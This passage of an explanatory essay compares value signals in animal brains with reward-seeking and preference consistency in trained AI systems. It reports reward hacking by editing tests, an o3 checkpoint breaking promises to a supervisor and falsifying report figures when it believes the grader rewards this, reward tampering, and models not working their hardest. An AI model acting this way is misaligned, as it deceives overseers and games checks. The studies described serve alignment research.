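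In monkeys, planned movement is unlikely to explain the neurons' responses. The neurons Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded responded the same way whichever side a juice was on, and *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports that this was typical of 786 neurons in two other monkeys. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found similar groups of neurons in mice, but those neurons' responses did depend on the side.

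Offer value neurons track a juice's value even when the monkey chooses the other juice, so they signal more than the choice. They also signal more than the juice's identity. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* describes neurons whose responses weakened as monkeys drank their fill of one juice, in line with the change in the monkeys' choices.

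Attention is harder to rule out because it affects these neurons. *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex* found that their activity followed the value of whichever item the monkey was attending to, even when its eyes didn't move. The brain may therefore evaluate one item at a time, with attention determining which one.

Hayden and Niv want a stricter test, in which a monkey sees two familiar pictures together, each signaling 0.1 ml of juice, and the experimenter checks whether its neurons respond as they do to a single picture signaling 0.2 ml. The monkey must not have seen the two pictures together before, or it could have learned to recognize the pair. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues came close to this test when they used their curves to predict responses to bundles they had not used to measure them, but the monkeys may have seen those bundles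 before.

Hayden and Niv also suggest changing an animal's preference for an item without changing the item's value, for instance by showing the animal the item repeatedly. If a neuron encodes value, its firing should then stay the same. This is a poor test for a utility function because utility measures preference, so if the animal now prefers the item, the item's utility has gone up.

A brain signal could track value perfectly and still play no part in choice. Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* reports that a weak current in the orbitofrontal cortex could raise the value of an offer and bias monkeys towards it. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that stimulation could also disrupt the comparison of offers without changing their values. These experiments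 suggest that the brain uses value signals to choose, although any current that favours one option would bias choices, whatever the neurons represent.

Experiments that damage or silence the orbitofrontal cortex have given conflicting results, according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that people with damage there made more cyclic choices among foods than other people, and that monkeys with damage there responded less to devaluation but kept their basic food preferences. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, report that animals don't need the region for simple choices between options whose value they have directly experienced. The region may therefore matter most when an animal must work out a value it has not experienced, as in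 a devaluation test.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge, who worked on the salt-lever experiment, divides reward into two parts. "Wanting" makes an animal approach something and work for it, and "liking" is the pleasure of getting it. Berridge and his colleagues judge liking from rats' faces, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve next to food, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more signs of pleasure.

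The two also differed in the salt experiment, where the rats wanted the salt lever before they had found out that salt now tasted good.

This casts doubt on the idea that one quantity both drives an animal's choices and measures how good the outcome is for it. Choices reveal wanting, so a utility function fitted to them may not measure pleasure well. Stauffer and colleagues hoped their dopamine recordings might connect utility with the satisfaction an animal gets from a reward, but if Berridge is right, dopamine is a poor measure of that satisfaction. An animal could still have a utility function in the computed sense if its brain made choices by comparing how much the animal wanted each option.

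### Is dopamine like money?

In *Viewing animals as economic agents*, Reinagel suggests that dopamine lets an animal compare unlike needs, such as food and water. A rat can have enough of either, and no amount of water makes up for having no food. Its brain must therefore track each need separately, but the rat has only one supply of time and energy to divide between them. Reinagel compares dopamine to money because it has no value in itself, an animal never has too much of it, and it represents all the goods that do have value.

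An animal with separate needs can still have a single utility function. If utility is √(food × water), for example, 4 units of food and 9 of water give a utility of 6, and without food the utility is 0 however much water there is. So a brain could track food and water separately and still combine them into one value.

One reader of the essay objected that dopamine has more to do with anticipating an outcome than with experiencing a reward, and a reply explained that it signals prediction errors. That makes dopamine an odd measure of value, because a fully expected meal produces no burst of it, however good the meal is. By that measure, a rat that always gets large meals would be no better off than one that always gets small ones.

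Prediction errors can still rank options within a single situation. If a rat expects 5, an outcome worth 10 produces an error of +5 and one worth 2 produces an error of −3. But the brain must put food and water on the same scale before it can subtract an expectation from a reward. Dopamine could carry values on that scale to the parts of the brain that learn, but something else has to determine how much water is worth a given amount of food. There may also be more than one scale, since some dopamine neurons respond most to signals of food and others to signals of fluid.

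### The critic in a machine

Neuroscientists have to use correlations to infer what a neuron's activity means, whereas the critic in an actor–critic program outputs an explicit value by design.

But the policy picks the program's actions, and the critic only helps to train it, so engineers can discard the critic after training without changing the program's choices. The remaining policy has no part that anyone has labelled as a value. A program can therefore learn from values without having a utility function in the computed sense. A Q-learning program, by contrast, chooses by comparing its estimates for each action and couldn't choose without them.

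But some policies contain unlabelled values. Engineers often train a program to keep its choices varied as well as to earn reward. For a single choice, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the action's reward and β sets how much variety counts. With β = 1, the four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops get probabilities of about 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by the same amounts as the rewards, so an observer can recover the rewards up to an added constant, which is also arbitrary in a utility function.

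A policy network may also keep traces of a discarded critic, especially if the two shared weights during training. An engineer who finds activity that predicts reward still has to determine whether it affects the network's choices, as a neuroscientist does with a value neuron. The engineer can test this better, by running the network twice in exactly the same situation and changing only that activity the second time.

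## What machines trained by reward come to pursue

A trained network may have collected its rewards while pursuing something other than reward, or without pursuing anything, so an engineer may not be able to find out what it wants by reading the reward function in its training code. Many people nevertheless assume that a trained agent's utility function is its reward function. Sutton and Barto seem to support this assumption in their textbook, where they call maximising total reward the agent's sole objective.

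In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents generally do not try to optimise reward. The question has since become harder because some language models do act on beliefs about what will earn them reward.

### What reward reinforces

Turner predicted that networks trained by reinforcement learning would not come to value the reward signal mainly for its own sake. He also denied that a reward function is a kind of utility function, because a utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward changes the learner.

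His example is someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite produces a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends. Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person mostly becomes more inclined to go for pizza. But someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might gradually come to care about reward itself.

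Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later discover that the button causes its rewards, but its training has never strengthened a decision to get reward. If it wants a tidy room, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying. Turner accepts that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, much as Olds's rats learned to press a lever for electric current to their brains.

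Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. To qualify, the robot would have to prefer pressing the reward button in a dirty room to cleaning the room without reward.

Someone who thinks of training as selection, as in Ringer's breeding analogy, may object that selecting for high reward should produce agents that want high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for fitness without making them want fitness. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for whatever always goes with it. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain ball, which is the only red object around. Let r be the reward, and let x be 1 when the robot reaches something red and 0 otherwise. In training, r and x are always equal, so the policy-gradient rule changes each weight by the same amount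 whichever number it uses:

α(r − b)g = α(x − b)g

The engineer would have got the same network by rewarding red objects, so the rewards alone can't determine whether the network pursues reward, the ball or anything red. That depends on what the network was like at the start and which of these goals it could learn most easily.

### Running past the coin

In a well-known example from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and reaching it earned the reward. The agent got very good at the game, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this agent as a case of the right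 output for the wrong reason.

A dog could make the same mistake. Suppose a trainer lays out cards numbered 1 to 9, asks the dog to add two numbers, and gives it a biscuit for putting a paw on the right answer. If the trainer only ever asks for 2 + 4, 5 + 1 and 3 + 3, the dog can earn every biscuit by learning to put its paw on 6. People watching may think it can add, but a dog that had learned only this would also choose 6 when asked for 2 + 2.

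The dog and the CoinRun agent may each have learned only a habit, so it would be rash to conclude that the dog wants to touch the 6 or that the agent wants to reach the right-hand side. The example shows that a reward function can be a poor guide to what an agent will do in a new situation, but it does not show which goal, if any, the agent has instead.

More varied training would fix both mistakes. The trainer could ask for sums with different answers, and the engineer could put the coin in different places. But moving the coin would not distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that wants the reward, because getting the coin still brings the reward in every level. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs cases where the agent can get one without the other.

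### What convergence theorems promise

Turner's view seems to conflict with theorems showing that certain algorithms, such as Q-learning, eventually find the policy with the highest discounted return. Turner points out that if such a theorem applied to people, they would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug found there.

The theorems apply only if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Suppose the first room of the corridor has a switch that gives a reward of 100. An agent that values going forward at 8.1 and the untried switch at 0 will never press the switch if it always chooses the higher-valued action. It would have to act at random now and then to discover the reward. A robot in the real world can't try everything, since some actions would destroy it.

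Even where the theorems apply, they guarantee only that the agent's actions will earn the most reward. They don't establish why the agent acts, and the corridor agent needs only a few stored numbers to act perfectly.

### Planners and language models

Turner focused his argument on model-free policy-gradient methods. He thought the main lessons would carry over to other methods, but not to AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. He expected AIXI to seize control of its reward. He suggested that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation consists of searching for good actions when it chooses. He also acknowledged that agents might care about reward to a lesser degree, as some people do.

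A planner that uses its reward function to score simulated futures has that function as its utility function, at least in the computed sense. It needn't pursue the reward signal itself. A chess planner, for example, pursues checkmate because its reward function scores checkmate highly. It simulates positions on a board, and its model of the game leaves out the computer that records the score, so it can't plan to alter the record. If the model included the computer, tampering with the score could become one of the planner's options.

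Critics have added that engineers keep the algorithms whose policies score best, which may favour designs that come closer to maximising reward. Turner doubted that this selection pressure was strong enough to produce policies that pursue reward.

In 2022 Turner argued that an agent would learn what reward is too late for reward to become its main goal, just as people come to value their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. In 2025 he conceded that this argument fails for a language model, which is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. If such a model sometimes considers what will score well, and doing so raises its score, then on Turner's account the reward will strengthen that way of thinking.

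Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimiser. He cites an experiment at Anthropic that gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why other researchers expect reward-seeking. Wanting reward is a simple motive that applies in every training task, so training may strengthen it more often than a motive that helps in only a few. A model with a secret long-term goal might also seek reward as a means to that goal, but this would take an extra step of reasoning that training may never exercise. Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that such motives will arise, and argues that related ones are about as plausible. For example, a model might want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want its developers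 to deploy it, whatever reward it gets.

Which of these a model wants may make little difference during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model that wants a high number in the log files where engineers record its reward. If the model edits the log files, the learning algorithm still uses the original reward, so training does not strengthen the motive. But if passing the tests is the model's best way to raise the logged number, doing so also raises the reward, and training strengthens the motive.

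Redwood Research describes a direct test for such motives, in which developers give a model control of its own training inside an isolated system, tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The test is difficult because the model may not believe the developers.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to test models without relying on the models' trust. A grader is whatever scores a model's answers, such as a program that runs tests on its code. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

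A model whose goal is to help its user and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards helping. To tell such models apart, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about what a grader or some other authority prefers. They did this by training it further on thousands of invented documents describing those preferences, including news articles, academic papers and company memos. They didn't simply describe a grader with unusual tastes in the prompt, because a capable model might have disbelieved this or recognised it as a test. The documents did not show AI models acting on the preferences, because the model might then have simply copied the behaviour.

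One new belief would not be enough. A model that learns that graders reward single quotation marks in code might start using them because it infers that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims. For the first copy, the grader wanted some feature, f, and another authority wanted the opposite. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the copies produce f:

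grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't − rate of f when the other authority wants f and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the other authority over the grader would have a negative gap.

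### How the gap grew during training

Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

They began with three choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set every pair of four authorities against each other, namely the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had simply believed the documents more readily, all the gaps should have grown. The increase was clear on short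 programming problems, but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, a model needs a restricted tool to finish a program, and can get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

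| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%, so the researchers converted each rate R in the style results to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. On that scale, the promise-breaking gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2.

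The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before seeing the documents, so they did not make it less honest. It became much more honest only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking rarer, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. In a second task, where a model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report to succeed, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

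### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose inclinations they knew, since nobody knows o3's in advance. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On one style choice, for instance, the copy trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap in favor of the grader over the user.

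On the other three sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which had been the least successful of the three and had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, since the training did move the model towards the user, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

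They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems with a weak grader. Both had learned to pass by editing the tests. On short problems, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than test editing.

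The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues warn that when their method finds nothing in a new model, the documents or the training recipe may be the cause. The failed replication is still a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

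### Hacking without seeking

AI systems often hack their rewards, and people have asked Turner whether this proves him wrong. He replies that his argument was about agents that seek the reward signal itself. A language model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may not be seeking the reward that results.

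*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' study, likewise explains that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. All four combinations are possible:

| | Doesn't act on beliefs about the grader | Acts on beliefs about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Earns reward in an unintended way | A model habitually marks difficult tests to be skipped | A model works out that the tests decide its score, and edits them |
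| Earns reward as intended | A chess program learns to win | A model keeps its promise because it thinks the grader rewards honesty |

An OpenAI program that played a boat-racing game in 2016, a well-known example of reward hacking, belongs in the top left. It went round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, and nothing suggests that it had any concept of a grader. Kelly the dolphin may belong there too, if she merely repeated what earned her fish.

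Training against bad behaviour will not necessarily remove a model that behaves honestly only to satisfy its grader. This model earns just as much reward as an honest one, so the reward gives the learning algorithm no basis for changing it. It may stop behaving honestly when it believes that the grader wants something else, or that nobody is grading.

Turner's reply is fair about hacking, but Højmark and colleagues' results are harder for him to dismiss. In one example, a user asked for an odd number while some stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered "4". This looks like choosing reward over the task, although the researchers picked the example because it was striking. It still falls short of what Turner says would prove him wrong: a model that makes such choices more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task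 and also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 checkpoints mostly tried to do what the grader would reward.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

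A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network's tendency to give the right answer in environment i depends on the sum s + ℓᵢ. Here s is the strength of a general strategy that works everywhere, and ℓᵢ is the strength of a skill that works only in environment i. Both start at zero. Each training episode in environment i raises s and ℓᵢ by the same amount, so s grows in every episode but each ℓᵢ grows only in its own environment. If N environments contribute equally, s ends up N times as large as each ℓᵢ:

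| Number of environments | General strategy's share of s + ℓᵢ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

In a new environment, where the network has no special skill, only the general strategy can guide it.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. Reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. In that model, each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

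These models explain why training should favor a general strategy, but not why that strategy should be seeking reward. Following the user's instructions also works in many environments. Reward-seeking earns more only when the grader rewards something the user did not ask for, as in Redwood Research's coding problems. The effect of varied training therefore probably depends on how often its graders make mistakes. Varied training would have taught the CoinRun agent to seek the coin, but with faulty graders it might teach a language model to seek high scores from them.

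### A resemblance to outcome devaluation

Højmark and colleagues' method closely resembles outcome devaluation, although they do not compare it with animal experiments. Like Adams and Dickinson's rats, the o3 checkpoints had to combine two things they had learned separately, without any reward to guide them. They had learned to write code in one kind of training and had learned what the grader scores highly from documents. The documents supplied the information that a network with fixed weights would otherwise lack in such a test.

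However, illness made the rats want their food pellets less, whereas the documents changed the model's beliefs about which action the grader would favor. A closer parallel would be a rat that learns that the lever and the chain have swapped foods, and switches from one to the other to get the food it prefers. Under Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, the o3 results are therefore better evidence of a belief about what an action achieves than of a desire for the result.

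A model could also pass by following a rule such as "work out what the grader prefers and do that", without wanting approval. To test whether it wants approval, an experimenter would have to make approval less attractive without changing the model's beliefs about what the grader prefers. New documents could claim that nobody uses the grader's scores any more. A model that seeks approval only to avoid further changes to itself should then stop trying to please the grader, but a model that values approval for its own sake and a model that follows the rule would both continue. Making the model dislike approval itself could distinguish these two, but nobody has an equivalent of lithium chloride that would do this.

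The models' written reasoning also gives some evidence. In one example, a late checkpoint wrote that OpenAI's leadership objects to any broken promise and that the grader would fail it if the tests failed, then decided to make the promise and break it. This is the kind of practical inference Dickinson and Pérez describe. But the researchers again selected the example, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does.

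The o3 results therefore suggest that a late o3 checkpoint partly satisfies the goal sense, with the grader's approval as the outcome. They provide little evidence about the computed sense. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of graders in its model Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This shows that the representation affects what the model does, but not that the model compares a value for each option.

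The results show which side a model takes in particular conflicts, but not whether those preferences are consistent with one another, as a utility function in the choice sense requires. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a given kind of situation. The same model might therefore try to please a grader when it writes code and pursue something else in conversation, and a single utility function would have to account for both.

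## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

Researchers have tested whether language models' preferences are internally consistent by having the models make thousands of choices, much as economists did with rats and monkeys.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer. The model had to answer with only A or B.

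### Fitting utilities to the answers

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated most questions ten times, put the options in both orders, and fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. In this model, an outcome's utility is a mean, μ, plus random noise with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

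P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and a pet parrot has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The bottom of the fraction is then 1, so the model should choose the kayak Φ(0.6) = 73% of the time. If the parrot's mean were −1, it should choose the kayak 98% of the time. Such a function predicts how often a model makes a choice, so it resembles the random-utility standard for the capuchins more than the strict one.

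More capable models had more consistent preferences. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models' choices formed cycles less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted the other choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

The spacing of these utilities depends on how often a model's choice between the same two options changes, whereas the spacing of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities depends on choices between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. A lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

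Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. This estimate comes from fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 between their values of b gives a tenfold exchange rate. An error of only 0.7 in that difference would double or halve the rate, so the direction of such a preference is more trustworthy than its size.

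There is also some evidence about the computed sense. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as the model read a description of the outcome. They found that in larger models the predictions came close to the fitted utilities, and they compare this with Stauffer and colleagues' recordings from monkeys. This doesn't show that the activity affects the model's choices, and the same is true of finding a neuron that tracks value.

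### When the options change places

GPT-4o answered "A" when option A was $3,000 and option B was a car, and "A" again when the options were swapped. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both positions, and when the amount was $1,000, it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking the same letter. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, and this averaging made the utilities fit the models' choices much better.

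However, averaging would also improve the fit if position bias sometimes outweighed a real preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this bias in models choosing between investment portfolios, each with an average return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. In models with public weights, they could read the score the model gives each answer letter before it answers. The model chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus the other letter's.

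One model, Qwen 3 14B, added about 1.4 on average to the score of whichever portfolio came first. Suppose it prefers portfolio X to portfolio Y by 1:

| | Score of first option minus second | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| X comes first | 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 | 92% |
| Y comes first | −1 + 1.4 = 0.4 | 40% |

Averaged over both orders, the model chooses portfolio X 66% of the time, which shows that it prefers X. But if someone asks only once and lists Y first, the model will probably choose Y.

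Across seven models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14% of choices when the higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had equal fitted utilities. Indifference can explain much of the 42%, but judging by the 14%, position also seems to override some weak preferences.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on several axioms. All twelve always favoured a portfolio that was better in both respects, and between 86% and 100% of the chains that could have formed a cycle were consistent. The models did much worse when offered a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. If each portfolio had a fixed utility, this addition should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On Buchanan and Foster's scale, 1 means these odds stay the same and 0.5 means they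 triple or fall to a third. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

Wording mattered as well. Buchanan and Foster describe a model's attitude to risk with

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is now the average return, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. For the model Ministral 3 8B, β was 0.0114 when the question was in full sentences but 0.0043 when the options were in a compact list. Consider a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. Leaving position aside, the fitted formulas imply that Ministral would take the riskier portfolio 38% of the time with the first wording and 53% with the second. Every model that Buchanan and Foster tested with other wordings remained averse to risk, but the strength of the aversion varied.

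Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or put the questions in the middle of programming work. The two results are compatible, because a model can reliably rank a child's life above a kayak and still be easily swayed between two similar portfolios.

Letting a model reason before it answers also changes its choices. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models satisfied the four axioms more often than other models did. One, Qwen3-4B, almost always accepted a gamble if its average payout was higher than the sure amount, and almost always declined it otherwise. But when the prompt asked it to feel mild fear, it never gambled. Reasoning did not remove the position bias in four of Buchanan and Foster's models, and in most of those four it strengthened or reversed the bias.

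### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model's preferences motivate it, it might work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted each model's utilities for saving people of various religions, people from various countries, and animals, and for adopting political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

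Some of those choices were easy to predict because outcomes in the first three groups included a number, such as saving 60 giant pandas, and the models almost always preferred to save more of the same kind. But the utilities also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, which didn't include quantities.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. In each prompt, Zhou and Ackerman told the model that its work would be entered in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. They gave the model two versions of each prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered.

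Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

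These percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons in the first row. Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve any model's work on any of the four tasks. A direct appeal reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal lengthened the reports on technical failures by about 66 words, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

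The models' work was better with the appeal than with the ordinary prompt, which shows that they could improve and that the judges could tell. The models were therefore probably not doing their best in the main test, where their work for a preferred outcome was no better than their work from the ordinary prompt, winning 48.6% of the time.

The win rate for high-ranked outcomes showed no reliable upward trend as the gap in utility grew, though it was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. If the high-ranked outcomes had simply not been attractive enough, they should have won more often when the gap was larger. Reasoning before writing didn't help on the essays either. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% when working for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no outcome at stake.

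The harmful outcomes were one exception. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and excluded answers in which a model refused to help. The remaining work was still worse than work with no outcome attached, so what the sponsor would fund did affect its quality.

This leaves open the possibility that models hold back when an outcome is worse than nothing happening but don't try harder when it is good. Many low-ranked outcomes in the main test were still good, such as saving a single jellyfish. But the low-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty, and larger utility gaps did not significantly improve the results for policies either. A better test would put the harmful causes, the good causes and "nothing happens" on one utility scale for each model.

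Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. So a fitted utility function may help to predict what a model recommends, but not how well it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's own tests left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

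### The comparison with animals

For an animal, choosing and working are often the same act. The rats in the milk experiment, for example, had to work for every drink they chose. A food that a rat prefers will usually also reinforce pressing a lever. The language models, by contrast, stated a preference with a single letter, and that preference did not carry over to their work.

But an animal's effort need not rise with the size of its reward. Reinagel's rats did more trials a day when the drops of water were smaller, because they needed the water. If Zhou and Ackerman had judged those rats only by whether they worked harder for larger drops, they might have concluded that the rats didn't want water. The models also wrote just as well when nobody offered them anything. That is stronger evidence that they didn't want the rewards, because an animal eventually stops working if its work brings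 it nothing.

Even so, Zhou and Ackerman's models only read about the outcomes. The experiment didn't save any pandas, and a model may not have treated the sponsor as real. A rat in a lever experiment has usually eaten the food and learned that pressing the lever produces it. The models' situation was more like that of people who read that a stranger will give to charity if they write a good essay, and some people might not try harder either.

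The experiment also tested whether preferred outcomes work as incentives, not whether they reinforce behaviour, because the models' weights did not change. If an engineer trained a model on these tasks, a high reward would reinforce the model's work just as well when paired with the outcome it ranks last.

### Preferences from human text

Language models learn a great deal before anyone rewards them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the resulting base model continues a text instead of following instructions. Engineers then post-train it, first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often with reinforcement learning after that.

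People's writing often expresses their preferences, so a model could learn to make consistent choices just by learning to predict that writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more closely, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. This is plausible, but they tested chat models, so similar post-training may also explain the resemblance.

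A single model can also produce different utility functions. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. These utilities are not evidence that the model itself wants what each politician wants. Its ordinary answers might likewise describe a helpful assistant character, which would explain their consistency without showing that the model wants anything.

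Buchanan and Foster use "innate" for the preferences a model brings to a choice when its instructions leave the choice open. Despite its title, their paper does not show which preferences a model has before post-training, because all twelve of its models had already been through it. The paper does show that a model can acquire a utility function without reward. Buchanan and Foster adjusted Llama 3.1 8B's weights until its scores for pairs of portfolios matched those given by a formula with a chosen β. For β targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the model's choices between new portfolios gave estimates of 0.00009 and 0.0046.

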